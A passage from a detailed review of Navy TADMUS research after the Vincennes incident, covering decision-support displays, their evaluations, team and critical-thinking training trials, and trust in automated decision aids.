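The prototype did not strictly follow the rule. It labeled each track a threat or a non-threat, ranked the tracks by priority, and displayed reminders of actions that were due. An officer could look up the reasons for a label but might well see the label first. Some officers in the baseline runs had kept their first assessment of a track throughout a scenario, and a label could become an officer's first assessment.

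### The quick-look panels

The upper part of the display dealt with one track at a time and was for decisions an officer had to make within seconds or a minute or two. Its main panel, the track profile, showed the selected track from the side, plotting its altitude against its distance from the ship. A trail showed where the aircraft had been and replayed each time the officer selected the track. The panel also outlined the area the ship's weapons could reach and the area from which, on a worst-case assumption, the aircraft could fire at the ship.

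The track profile would have shown Flight 655 as a rising line, so nobody would have had to subtract altitude readings to tell that it was climbing. But the panel could not identify the aircraft, and if the crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, the panel would presumably have shown it inside a fighter's firing range.

The response manager, displayed below the profile, charted the actions that the ship's orders required for that track, such as warning it, illuminating it with radar or preparing the ship's defenses. A bar for each action showed the distances at which it would be effective. A line running down from the profile marked the aircraft's current distance, so the officer could see which actions were due, which he had missed and which could wait. Colors marked completed actions.

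The response manager was partly a command display, because each bar named an action. Hutchins and colleagues argued that it also showed the reason for the action, since a line showed when the aircraft was close enough for the action to work. They hoped this would avoid a "checklist mentality". The designers had good reason to include reminders, because most errors in the baseline runs were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures.

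The track summary gave the same track's details in words and numbers, including its IFF replies and any intelligence about it. In DSS-2, an arrow next to the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing, descending or level. Admiral Crowe had asked for something like this in 1988, when he reviewed the investigation of the Vincennes. In 1996, Morrison and colleagues still described the arrow as unique to the DSS and wrote that officers using conventional systems had to infer the trend.

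An officer who studies one track closely may neglect the others. The first DSS therefore listed the ten highest-priority tracks at the bottom of the screen, with the latest alert about each. DSS-2 replaced the list with a row of buttons, ordered from most urgent on the left to least urgent on the right. The buttons moved when priorities changed, and the designers expected the movement to draw the officer's eye away from whatever he was fixed on. A colored patch on a button meant that something had happened since he last looked at that track. The alerts gave their age in minutes instead of the time of day, so he did not have to calculate it.

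The DSS was for the CO and TAO themselves, so Captain Rogers would have had his own display of the aircraft's climb and would not have depended on a chain of spoken reports. It would not necessarily have helped his adviser on the Vincennes, who did not look at the altitude on his own console.

### The basis for assessment

The "basis for assessment" panel bore most directly on premature commitment. It showed the evidence behind the software's label for a track. The officer could choose any of three conclusions (potential threat, non-threat or unknown), and the panel then listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions required to accept it. It also showed what information was missing.

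The layout came from the research on jurors that the program had adopted as its theory of story building. For each possible conclusion, the software tried to account for every piece of data. If an item contradicted the conclusion, the software supplied an assumption that would explain it. The slow aircraft from Iran, which the anti-air warfare coordinator on a cruiser had puzzled over in one of the interview incidents, might have appeared like this:

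| | Potential threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Comes from Iran, flies low, sends no radar signals, does not answer IFF | Flies slowly |
| Evidence against | Flies slowly | Comes from Iran, flies low, sends no radar signals, does not answer IFF |
| Assumptions | The aircraft carries a weapon, and the pilot has some way to find the ship | The transponder is off or broken, and the pilot has a harmless reason to fly low |

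The entries are illustrative, except for the assumption about a weapon, which is Morrison and colleagues' example. They pointed out that an officer who saw this assumption could ask a friendly aircraft to fly out and look. Each of the other assumptions could prompt a similar check. The non-threat column would also have given the coordinator the correct explanation, that the pilot had left his transponder off.

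The panel did some of what the critical thinking course taught officers to do themselves. In particular, it gave them an alternative story at the touch of a button, even if the first one still seemed plausible.

Hutchins and colleagues expected the panel to reduce bias because people who assess a situation tend to think of only a few hypotheses, based on early data, and find it hard to add others later. They cited a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts by Tolcott and Marvin, which found that displays could reduce confirmation bias by explicitly showing uncertainty about enemy positions. They also cited a 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath, which found strong evidence of confirmation bias and three other biases in naval personnel with air defense experience. The naval study supports the need for such a panel, and the Army study gives some reason to think it could work, although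 an intelligence analyst usually has much more time than a TAO.

Hutchins and colleagues write that each item of data pointed directly to one of the panel's predefined conclusions. This was a serious limitation, because the same fact can support different conclusions. The coordinator on the cruiser thought that the slow aircraft's radar silence fitted an attack. On the Vincennes, Rogers held his fire partly because the approaching aircraft was sending out no radar signals, and the captain of the Sides dismissed that aircraft as a threat partly for the same reason. A fixed rule for radar silence would have contradicted either the coordinator or the two captains. The officer could still have overruled the software, but only if he noticed that the item was in the wrong list.

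False data would also have caused problems. The military code that the Vincennes's crew attributed to Flight 655 probably came from another aircraft. The panel would presumably have listed it as evidence of a threat, making it seem more authoritative than a petty officer's report over a headset. An officer would have had a reason to question the code only if the designers had included the assumption that it came from the selected track.

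### Eight teams, with and without the displays

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version of the DSS in the DEFTT simulator with eight expert teams, focusing on each team's CO and TAO. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the DSS and two with only the standard displays. The scenarios involved many tracks, little time and several aircraft whose intent was hard to judge. The researchers trained the officers on both systems, gave them two practice scenarios, and varied the order of scenarios and displays across teams.

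This design was stronger in one respect than either trial of the critical thinking course, because each team served as its own comparison. An unusually able team would raise the scores in both conditions. The main results were:

| Measure | Runs with the DSS, compared with runs without it |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks named early in the scenario | More (significant) |
| Critical tracks named in the middle | More (significant) |
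| Critical tracks named late | About the same |
| Defensive actions taken in time against imminent threats | More (significant) |
| Tracks warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer (significant) |
| Messages discussing a track's intent or future actions | No difference |
| Share of messages about critical tracks | Slightly higher (not significant) |

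The researchers asked the officers at set times to name the tracks of greatest tactical interest and compared their answers with those of five subject-matter experts. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the DSS made no difference late in the scenarios because the critical tracks had become obvious by then. If so, the benefit was earlier warning, which gives an officer more ways to respond.

The officers also rated the DSS highly, giving it 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. Observers checked once a minute and found them attending to it in 66% of checks. COs tended to use it to follow a track's behavior and see which actions were complete, while TAOs more often used it to read exact figures. Both groups used the track summary, track profile and response manager most.

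Officers had less use for a panel called "comparison to norms", which used colored squares to show whether a track's speed, altitude and other features fitted a typical threat. It was meant to help with feature matching, the way officers made most of their assessments. They did not like it or use it as intended, so the researchers dropped it from DSS-2. But one part of it was popular. An officer who moved the cursor over the square for radar signals could read that the signal came from a particular radar, that F-1 aircraft carried that radar, and that the threat was an Exocet missile. Normally he would have had to ask the electronic warfare operator for this information.

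### Better judgment or useful reminders

The priority list may explain much of the result for critical tracks. The officers had to name the most important tracks while a ranked list of tracks was on the screen. If the software's ranking agreed with the experts', an officer could have scored well by reading it out. A high score would then show that the ranking was good, but not that the officer understood the situation better. The list would still be useful at sea, where officers sometimes overlook a track altogether.

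The response manager reminded officers when defensive actions were due, which may be why they took more of these actions on time. Morrison and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to earlier recognition of danger. Reminders alone don't explain the pattern, because the same panel covered warnings and illuminations, which did not increase.

The researchers had predicted that officers with a better picture of events would take defensive actions earlier and provocative ones, such as warnings and illuminations, later. Only the first prediction held. Several of the subject-matter experts argued that warnings and illuminations might not be good measures in these scenarios, since a commander who knew that a track was harmless could reasonably leave it alone. This is plausible, but it means that almost any result could count as a success, because more warnings could have been taken as better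 compliance with the rules of engagement and fewer as better judgment. In the incident with the slow aircraft, illumination also got the pilot to identify himself.

A decrease in spoken data could help prevent another Vincennes, because a report can be garbled each time one person passes it to another. The statistical evidence for the decrease is thin, though. The published test (t = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value just under .05. There were eight teams, so 15 degrees of freedom imply that each team was counted twice, and two results from the same team are not independent. The same t value from eight independent comparisons would give a p-value of about .07.

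Morrison and colleagues report in their abstract that teams using the DSS sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but their own breakdown found no overall difference in clarification messages. These messages, about a fifth of the total, changed mainly in subject. With the DSS, fewer concerned speed, altitude or radar signals, and somewhat more concerned ambiguous orders, though the increase was not significant. Officers using the DSS tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and the researchers think this encouraged the rest of the team to ask when an order was unclear. More questions of this sort would be welcome, because people in a combat center can confuse similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033.

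The abstract also credits the DSS with greater confidence and lower workload, but the paper contains no measurement of either.

The finding most relevant to premature commitment is that the teams exchanged less data but discussed intent no more than before. The researchers had thought that teams freed from exchanging basic data might spend the time discussing a track's intent or what to do about it. The officers may have thought about intent silently, since the evidence was on the screen, but the recordings can't show this.

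Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, with or without the DSS. The officers rated the basis for assessment panel highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, but that is an opinion, and they used the panel less than the ones above it. The best evidence is that the displays helped officers defend their ships in time, which would have been valuable on the Stark. It gives little reason to think the displays would have prevented the mistake made on the Vincennes.

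### Why nobody could say which panel worked

The evaluation tested the display as a whole. Morrison and colleagues blame limited resources for the lack of separate panel tests, but *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) also describes a problem of method. Researchers would normally test a panel by removing it and seeing whether performance fell. But the panels overlapped and worked together. The track profile and response manager, for example, shared a distance scale. Removing one panel would change how officers used the others. Experienced officers are also good at making up for a poor display, so their performance might not fall even if the missing panel was useful.

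The researchers therefore tried to find out where officers looked. They fitted four COs and three TAOs with head-mounted eye trackers and ran each through an easier and a harder scenario. The results were preliminary, partly because nearby equipment had interfered with the recordings.

The officers looked at the DSS about five and a half times a minute, for no more than about three seconds each time on average. They therefore spent at most about 30% of their time on it, much less than the 66% in the earlier evaluation. The officers and scenarios were different, but the difference in method probably explains more of the gap. An observer who checks once a minute may well count an officer as using the display when he has just glanced at it or is about to. The 66% is better understood as a sign that officers kept returning to the display than as the share of time they spent reading it.

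COs looked for longer at a time than TAOs, who relied more on the separate map. The officers' habits varied widely, and more so in the harder scenario. Designers who want every officer to see the evidence against his assessment can't assume that officers under pressure will all look in the same places.

To study the individual panels, the researchers showed officers still images of the display and asked questions such as where a track was, what priority it deserved, and why the officer might be wrong about it. They had analyzed only one TAO's answers when they published. When asked why he might be wrong, which the researchers called a critical thinking question, he looked at the basis for assessment all five times, as subject-matter experts had predicted. He also looked at the response manager and the priority list all five times, though the experts had expected those panels to be relevant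 in only about a third of cases.

Morrison and colleagues concluded from this that the display might not support critical thinking as well as it could, and that a better one would gather the relevant information in fewer places. That is reasonable for an officer who has only seconds to decide. But an officer asked why he might be wrong has good reason to look everywhere, because he doesn't yet know where the mistake is. A display that sent him straight to one panel would save time but make him more dependent on what the designers had put there. The data cover only one officer and five trials, too few to show which design is better.

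The question was also artificial because, as in the trials of the course, somebody prompted the officer to doubt his assessment. It would be more useful to measure how often officers opened the basis for assessment on their own when a track's behavior was contradictory, and whether they changed their minds afterward.

### DSS-2 and its usability test

The officers in the eight-team evaluation had complained that the display was separate from the map. They had to look at another screen to locate a track, and the DSS had not reduced the number of questions about location. DSS-2 put a map on the left of a pair of touch screens and the panels on the right. The map could show each track's past course and the air corridors that airliners use, so an officer could see whether an unidentified aircraft had stayed inside one, as Flight 655 did. It could also mark the 12-mile limit of territorial airspace.

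Other changes let officers see more tracks at once and adjust the recommended actions to their own preferences. An officer could also view the situation from another friendly ship's position to check whether that ship was the more likely target. This check corresponds to the opportunity slot in the course's hostile-intent template. It would have been useful in the incident near the La Salle, where the approaching aircraft was heading for the ship under escort.

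Officers had also asked to be able to override the software's priorities and threat labels. Morrison and colleagues took this as a sign that officers reach an intermediate conclusion, such as a track's priority, and base the next one on it. If the software's conclusion differs from theirs, everything the software derives from it is of little use to them. But an officer who has committed himself too early could also change the label to match his judgment, and the display would then no longer show him that there was another view.

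Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, tested whether people could operate DSS-2. He was a Navy lieutenant writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and he set three targets in advance:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants complete 90% of tasks successfully | Missed |
| Participants rate the display at least "somewhat easy" to use | Missed |
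| Participants are at least "somewhat satisfied" with it | Met |

Some tasks were simple, such as finding track 7012 on the map or displaying track numbers. Others were close to the purpose of the display. Participants had to identify potential threats and work out whether a track was near enough to fire at the ship.

All the participants said they enjoyed using DSS-2 and thought it would be a significant step forward, even though they could not complete enough of the tasks. This is a reason for caution about the high ratings in the earlier evaluation, because people can like a display and believe it helps them while still misreading it. But a usability study is supposed to find faults while designers can still fix them, and Schmorrow recommended changes to the parts that had caused trouble.

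He deliberately did not examine whether DSS-2 improved decisions. His questions about individual components covered the map, toolbar, priority buttons, track profile, response manager and track summary. They did not cover the basis for assessment, the panel meant to guard against bias, so the study adds nothing about it.

In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) again reported the favorable results from the eight teams, this time adding that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

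### Displays combined with training

The program's last experiment was supposed to address training. In 1996 Hutchins and colleagues planned to use a modified basis for assessment to give officers practice and feedback in critical thinking. By 1999 the plan had grown into a comparison of sixteen teams at the school in Newport, half of them with both the displays and the training.

Johnston and colleagues also used the DSS to teach. An instructor could replay a practice scenario on it, pause at a difficult moment, and show the whole team what the aircraft had really been doing. The team could then discuss how to handle a similar case. Junior members also saw what was on the CO's and TAO's screens, which could teach them what they did and did not need to report.

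This was a sensible way to give officers feedback they rarely get at sea, but it made the experiment harder to interpret. The trained teams spent two days on the exercise, while the control teams spent one. The trained teams also learned from the displays before the test and then used them during it. The researchers had run the five earlier display-only teams mainly to refine the procedure.

The measures were broader than in the eight-team evaluation. Besides having raters score the teams' actions, the researchers would ask the CO and TAO for their threat priorities. Team members would rate their own workload, which Morrison and colleagues had claimed to reduce but had not reported measuring. An eye tracker would record where the TAO looked at critical moments, and the researchers would estimate his mental effort from his pupil size.

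The DSS and the simulator ran the same scenario side by side, but their software did not communicate, so people playing roles on the radio circuits had to improvise to cover any differences. By June 1999, eight of the sixteen teams had finished, four from each group, and the others were due to take part that month and in September. Johnston and colleagues were still analyzing the data, so their paper gives the plan and the hypotheses but no results.

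### From the laboratory toward the fleet

The record contains only plans for moving the displays toward the fleet. Schmorrow wrote in September 1998 that DSS-2 was still a prototype and that the Navy would formally test it aboard a ship in 1999. Nine months later, Johnston and colleagues listed parts of the DSS among the TADMUS products moving to another project, the Multi-Modal Watchstation. Neither source shows that any panel became standard equipment on a warship.

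Four Defense Department laboratories worked with universities and industry to develop the watchstation, a new combat center console. Its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, wanted to know whether a smaller air warfare team could use it to do the work of a full one. Johnston and colleagues described a demonstration that would compare the two teams.

This was a different use for the displays. The DSS had helped a full team notice critical tracks sooner and exchange less data. If the Navy used that gain to remove people, the remaining officers might have no more time to examine an ambiguous track than before, and they would have fewer colleagues to disagree with them. On the Vincennes, another officer in the room called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft.

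## Other trials of decision training

The officer who voiced his doubt on the Vincennes did not change the outcome. The critical thinking course taught officers to question their own assessments, but it did little to help them get their doubts heard by others. TADMUS researchers also trained whole teams, and later researchers tried critical thinking training with soldiers, Marines and a new generation of naval officers.

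### Training the whole team

Serfaty, Entin and colleagues at the company Alphatech thought that good teams cope with stress by changing how they work. In quiet periods, an operator asks for information and somebody supplies it. As pressure rises, members of a good team stop asking, because each knows what the others need and sends it unprompted. The researchers called this implicit coordination, and it depends on members having much the same picture of the situation.

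Alphatech built the Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) course around the idea and tested the course in the DEFTT simulator. Green, a Navy lieutenant commander who had taken part in the experiment as a student, analyzed the results in his master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994).

Twelve teams of five, half in Monterey and half in Newport, each went through two combat scenarios before the training period and two after it. Four teams served as controls. Four learned to recognize the signs of stress and adapt to it, such as by watching for overloaded colleagues and helping them. They watched acted examples of good and bad teamwork and then practiced on the simulator. The last four had the same training plus a procedure in which the TAO told everyone every three minutes how he saw the situation, so that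 the others needed to speak up only about anything that differed from his account.

Observers rated the teams on seven-point scales:

| Group | Performance, before and after | Teamwork, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 3.56 and 3.58 | 3.40 and 3.53 |
| TACT | 3.56 and 4.28 | 3.54 and 4.26 |
| TACT with regular reports from the TAO | 4.69 and 5.52 | 4.56 and 5.42 |

Training significantly improved both performance (p = .011) and teamwork (p = .008). Every team faced the same two scenarios before and after training, with the stress levels switched, but the controls hardly improved, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the gains. The p-values are too low, though, because Green analyzed the 24 post-training scores as if they were independent, when each team contributed two.

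The teams that heard regular reports from the TAO finished highest, but they had started more than a point ahead. They gained only slightly more than the other trained teams, and Green did not test that difference. He was uneasy about the ratings because different observers worked at the two sites and their scores followed different patterns.

The level of stress had no conclusive effect on either measure. The course was designed to protect teams against stress, but there was no clear loss of performance for it to prevent. Green doubted that a laboratory could reproduce the stress of being at sea. He also pointed out that one unknown, uncooperative aircraft can trouble a crew as much as five aircraft and half a dozen surface craft.

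Any test of stress exposure training, another method associated with the program, faces the same problem. Trainees learn how stress is likely to affect them, practice ways of coping, and then do the task while instructors gradually add stressors. To show that the training works, researchers must find stressors that make untrained people perform worse, then show that trained people's performance drops less. The TACT trial can't show this because its teams learned about stress and coordination together, so the gains might have come from either.

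TACT's observers scored teams during a running scenario, which is closer to real decision-making than a written answer. But the scenarios often left an aircraft's intent unresolved, and the experiment was not meant to judge whether decisions were right. The higher scores therefore show better teamwork and procedure, but not fewer mistakes about who was hostile. The teams took their final scenarios immediately after training, so the experiment also did not test whether the improvement lasted.

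The TAO's reports could even encourage premature commitment. A TAO who has wrongly decided that a track is an F-14 will repeat the mistake to the whole room every three minutes. As a safeguard, the others are supposed to report contrary evidence, but a petty officer may hesitate to contradict the officer running the room. Green wanted the training to warn subordinates about this and tell them to speak up when they disagreed, since one of them might know a critical fact that the TAO did not.

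Six years later, *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battle Command* (Riedel, Morath and McGonigle, 2001) recorded Serfaty's conclusion that researchers had paid very little attention to critical thinking in command teams.

### Army officers and an invented island

Cohen and colleagues tested a version of their course on Army battlefield problems. Twenty-nine officers at Fort Lewis had 90 minutes of training, while eight at Fort Riley served as controls. The controls averaged 13 years of military experience and the trained officers 10, but the difference was not significant.

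In the first part of the training, officers recalled an assessment they had felt certain of and applied the crystal ball technique to it. In one class, an officer was sure that the enemy would cross a river at a shallow, sheltered point close to its present position. The class found nine ways he could be wrong. For example, the enemy might expect a defense there, or might have no equipment for crossing the river at all. Trainees learned to deal with each possibility by checking it, changing the plan to make it less likely, preparing for it, or accepting it as a known risk. In the second part, they recalled being surprised and practiced explaining the signs they had dismissed. The course left out the quick test and the hostile-intent template.

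For the test, officers read about the invasion of an imaginary island called Arisle and the American response. Each problem gave an assessment, such as a prediction that the islanders would generally support an American landing. The officers wrote what was good and bad about the reasoning and rated their agreement with the assessment from 1 to 5. They then read new information, for instance that a radical party had been drawing large crowds, and answered again.

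| Measure after training | Controls | Trained officers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per answer, adjusted for earlier scores | 1.73 | 2.25 | .133 |
| Quality of arguments, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.13 | .061 |
| Accuracy on problem 12, out of 5 | 2.125 | 3.731 | .039 |
| Accuracy on problem 14, out of 5 | 3.625 | 4.321 | .026 |
| Confidence on problem 14, out of 2 | 1.375 | 0.679 | .026 |

Training did not significantly increase the number of arguments or improve their quality, although the report concludes that the trained officers' arguments were of higher quality. The best support for that conclusion is that a smaller share of their statements were neutral or irrelevant (25%, against 39% for controls). But the 408 statements in this comparison were treated as independent, although only 36 officers wrote them.

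In the Army trial, the trained officers also did not devote a significantly larger share of their arguments to evidence against the assessment. In the two Navy trials, the most consistent result had been that trained officers found more conflicting evidence. The Navy's booklets had asked for such evidence directly, while the Army's question was more open. Officers may therefore look for conflicting evidence mainly when told to, although the Army trial was small enough that it could have missed a real effect.

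Accuracy was 5 minus the distance between an officer's rating and that of a retired lieutenant general. Confidence was the distance between the officer's rating and the midpoint of the scale, "don't know". On problem 14, average accuracy and average confidence add up to exactly 5 in both groups, as they would if the general had answered "don't know". If he did, the trained officers' higher accuracy and lower confidence are the same result, because ratings closer to the midpoint were also closer to his.

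Training lowered confidence on problem 14, which the general had picked in advance as the problem most likely to show the benefit of training. Cohen and colleagues report that training did not lower confidence, but this is a fair description only of the other problems, none of which showed a significant overall change. For a course intended to prevent premature commitment, the result on problem 14 is encouraging and more informative than finding that confidence stayed the same.

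Training had the opposite effect on problem 12. The expert strongly agreed with the assessment, even after the new information. The controls leaned against it on average, while the trained officers leaned towards accepting it. The results on the two problems suggest that the course did not simply make officers skeptical of everything.

There are several reasons for caution:

- The published statistics imply that only four controls answered each of these two problems after the training period.
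- Training significantly improved average accuracy on two of eight problems. If the problems were independent and training did nothing, two or more such results would turn up about 6% of the time.
- A second expert's ratings differed from the general's by about 1.2 points on average, which is more than the 0.7-point gap between trained officers and controls on problem 14.

The new information also let the researchers look for both errors that an order effect can reflect, giving the latest evidence too much weight and clinging to a first view. On three problems, officers who had agreed with an assessment turned against it too readily when they read further, which suggests the first error. Training appeared to reduce the first error on two problems and the second on two others, but only one of these four effects was significant.

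Officers took this paper test of reasoning on the same day as the training. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that fading memory or "the fog of war" might erase what officers had learned just when they needed it.

### From the staff college to the web

The Army adopted parts of the method anyway. Its staff college used the search for hidden assumptions in an experimental class, and the students thought their expertise had risen by 20%. The college then included this and other thinking skills in a required course.

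A later Army program put critical thinking training on the web. The prototype taught two skills, and an expanded version taught eight. *Critical Thinking Training for Army Officers* (Fischer, Spiker and Riedel, 2009) describes the research behind the program. The researchers first tried to find out what makes people think critically. They gave 26 psychology students short accounts of research to understand, judge or simply identify by topic.

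The students were more likely to think critically when information was conflicting, disordered or uncertain. More substantial material did not have the same effect, and under some conditions the students thought harder about less substantial material. Fischer and colleagues suggested that information systems should highlight inconsistencies, because people may not question a substantial account any more than a thin one. This supports the reasoning behind the TADMUS "basis for assessment" panel, which set out the evidence against each conclusion, though results from psychology students reading paragraphs may not apply to a TAO watching a track.

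The researchers also surveyed 18 officers at Fort Hood about which skills were important in command and which they had seen done badly. The staff college built the resulting list of skills into every major block of its common core course. The list reflects what officers thought they needed. That is a sensible basis for choosing topics, but it does not show that teaching those skills improves decisions.

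There is some evidence that the web course worked. *Validation of the model*, a page in a training vendor's manual, describes a series of controlled studies in which the course improved officers' understanding and analysis of information and made them more sensitive to likely errors. Participants also found it relevant to their work and liked going at their own pace. This account is second-hand, and the studies again measured how well people interpret written information. Those results give little idea of what officers would do in command, or how much they would remember weeks later.

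### Prompts during an exercise

People who consider contrary evidence only when asked might benefit from being asked at the right moment. *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of Real-time Metacognitive Feedback* (Milham, Pharmer and Fok, 2013) tested a version of this idea on 36 department-head students at the Navy's school in Newport. Each student played the TAO in a computer exercise in which unidentified fast attack craft approached. The student had to keep the craft on radar, get a visual identification, and bring weapons to bear before the craft were close enough to fire.

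In one group, the computer checked the student's actions and sent a message when he fell behind. The messages appeared to come from other ships, so they did not interrupt the exercise. If a student had not arranged to identify a craft visually, the first message mentioned that a drone was available. If he still did nothing, the next mentioned that the drone could be used for visual identification. The other group had no prompts and received a summary of events at the end.

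Afterward, students answered a questionnaire about the best courses of action and the reasons for them. The prompted group's overall score was not significantly higher (p = .052). On the questions related to the prompts, the prompted group averaged 5.61 correct answers and the other group 4.33, a difference that Milham and colleagues report as significant. However, they tested only for differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about .07.

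The prompts also came close to supplying the answers. Students who had not used their helicopter properly received a message that it could provide radar and weapons coverage against the approaching craft. On the questionnaire afterward, 44% of the prompted group named the helicopter as the best asset for weapons coverage, compared with 17% of the others. The prompted students may have reflected on their decisions, as the researchers intended, or just remembered the message.

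Similarly, when another helicopter developed a fault and had to land, eight students, all in the prompted group, sent it to the correct ship after a message recommended that ship. This measured students' actions rather than their questionnaire answers, but it mainly shows that they followed good advice. Milham and colleagues were still extracting the rest of the data on what students did in the simulator. They gave the questionnaire right after the exercise, and none of the prompts they describe asked students to consider why their assessment of a craft might be wrong.

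### Learning from experts' reasons

A tactical decision game is a short scenario in which players have to decide what to do with incomplete information. The *Marine Corps Gazette* has published such games and printed the best of its readers' solutions the following month. In a pilot study, Dutch researchers combined such games with critical thinking training. The games were supposed to give students a stock of familiar tactical patterns, and the critical thinking training was for problems that fitted none of them. According to *Critical thinking in tactical decision games*, the training met its objectives, and both instructors and students considered its in-depth treatment of problems essential. Their opinions are not evidence that the students would make better decisions, immediately or weeks later.

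Games work best with a skilled instructor, who is often hard to find. In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) evaluated a method that doesn't need one. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. The trainee reads a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, he ranks a few options, which may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to seek, and writes down his reasons. He then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what they considered that he didn't. If the experts disagreed, he may also see a minority view.

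ShadowBox gives the trainee an expert's reading of the same evidence, which STEP does not guarantee. The officer can compare the expert's reasons with his own story without having to invent an alternative story himself.

Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire lieutenants, who each worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last one, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers along the way scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. This is a better comparison than the one in the first Navy trial of the critical thinking course, because the controls practiced on the same scenarios and lacked only the feedback. But Hintze did not adjust for how good the two groups had been at the start.

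Klein and Borders then used ShadowBox to teach troops how to deal with civilians without creating hostility. In a study of 59 people, three hours of training on paper improved Marines' scores by 28% compared with a control group. In a study of 30, an hour on a tablet improved soldiers' scores by 21%. Both results were statistically significant. Borders worked for a company named after the method and Klein had ties to it, so an independent trial would be valuable.

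All three trials measured judgment on paper, scoring trainees by how closely their rankings agreed with the experts'. Klein and Borders say there is no single correct way to rank the options, yet a trainee who disagrees with the panel for a good reason loses points. After a few scenarios, trainees may also have learned what this kind of panel tends to prefer. Hintze's results come from the day of the training, so they don't show whether firefighters still thought this way weeks later.

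### Whether the training carries over to new tasks

*Evaluation Of The Critical Thinking Course Of The NATO Innovation Hub* compared people who took the course with a control group. To the researchers' surprise, taking the critical thinking test twice was enough to raise scores, and the course itself added only a trend toward further improvement. This is a good reason to discount improvements in studies without a control group, including the second Navy trial of the TADMUS course.

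Even a real improvement might not transfer, or carry over, to a different task. At the Army workshop that Riedel and colleagues documented, the psychologist Diane Halpern argued that critical thinking skills transfer to new situations if instructors teach for transfer. This usually means having students use the same method on problems that look different, so that they learn to recognize when it applies. The participants recommended that the Army train this way, and said that researchers still had to develop valid measures of critical thinking. Without such measures, it is hard to tell whether the skills have transferred.

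The trials tested people only on tasks close to their training. TACT teams repeated their earlier scenarios at a different level of stress, and the Army officers applied the crystal ball technique to new problems about one island. The Navy students who received prompts answered questions about the exercise they had just finished. The firefighters in Hintze's trial faced a new scenario, but it was in their own line of work and in a familiar format.

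Recent research on debiasing is modestly encouraging. The average improvement in the 2025 meta-analysis by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues would put the average trained person ahead of about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. But that average can't show how much training against confirmation bias in particular helps people with a task they haven't practiced.

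Noticing that the method applies may be the hard part for an officer. Someone who has learned to question a predicted river crossing would have to recognize, perhaps months later and with no instructor present, that a report about an aircraft's altitude should be questioned in the same way. Neither the Army trial nor the Navy's trials of the course tested whether officers could do this.

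## Critical thinking about automated aids, 1997–2005

Officers may also need to question reports that come from software. By 1997 the developers of the R/M model were applying it to people who work with decision aids, which are programs that interpret data or recommend actions. Marvin Cohen had worked on a related problem for the Army before TADMUS. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) examined how to divide air defense work between a person and a computer.

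The model needed little change to apply to automated aids, because the conclusion an officer examines can come from an aid instead of his own memory. Cohen and colleagues had built a computer version of the model in which one component learned to recognize situations and another learned when to intervene in that process. A person supervising a decision aid has the same role as the second component. Although he can usually work out why he thinks a track is hostile, he may have no way to find out why the software classified it as hostile.

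### Trust as a judgment about conditions

People make mistakes both by relying on automated equipment and by rejecting it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for a day or more, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The sailors may have trusted machines too much and the mill workers too little.

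Cohen, the automation psychologist Raja Parasuraman and other colleagues first set out a different account in a 1997 report, *Trust in Decision Aids*. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), their model defines trust as an argument about how well an aid will perform in a particular context. Expressed as a number, trust is the probability that the aid's action is correct, given the aid and the situation. The usual problem is therefore "inappropriate trust", in which the user doesn't understand what makes the aid perform well or badly.

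Suppose an aid identifies aircraft correctly 90% of the time, but depends heavily on a data link to other units (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Share of tracks | Aid is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data link working | 80% | 98% |
| Data link down | 20% | 58% |
| All tracks | 100% | 90% |

A user who trusts the aid at exactly 90% is right on average, but he trusts it slightly too little when the link is working and far too much when it is down. Telling him to be more skeptical in general would help when the link is down but hurt when it is working. He needs to know that the link matters and whether it is working.

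Since trust in an aid is an argument, the user can check it for the same flaws as any other argument. There is a gap if he has no evidence of how the aid performs in bad weather, and a conflict if another sensor contradicts the aid. His trust may also rest on an unexamined assumption, for example if the aid's good record comes from exercises where every friendly aircraft had a working transponder.

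How he should then use the aid depends on his trust in it, the stakes and the time available. His basic choices are to accept its conclusion, check it or override it. This is close to the quick test, with doubt about the aid taking the place of doubt about the situation. A simple way to write the rule for checking is:

chance that the aid is wrong × chance that a check would reveal it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the delay

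A check that catches half of all errors has a 21% chance of preventing a mistake when the link is down and a 1% chance when the link is working. A 1% chance may still justify a two-second check if the mistake would kill a planeload of people. Low trust in the aid is not enough to justify overriding it, because an aid that is right 58% of the time could still be more accurate than the user's own guess.

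### The helicopter associate and target recognition

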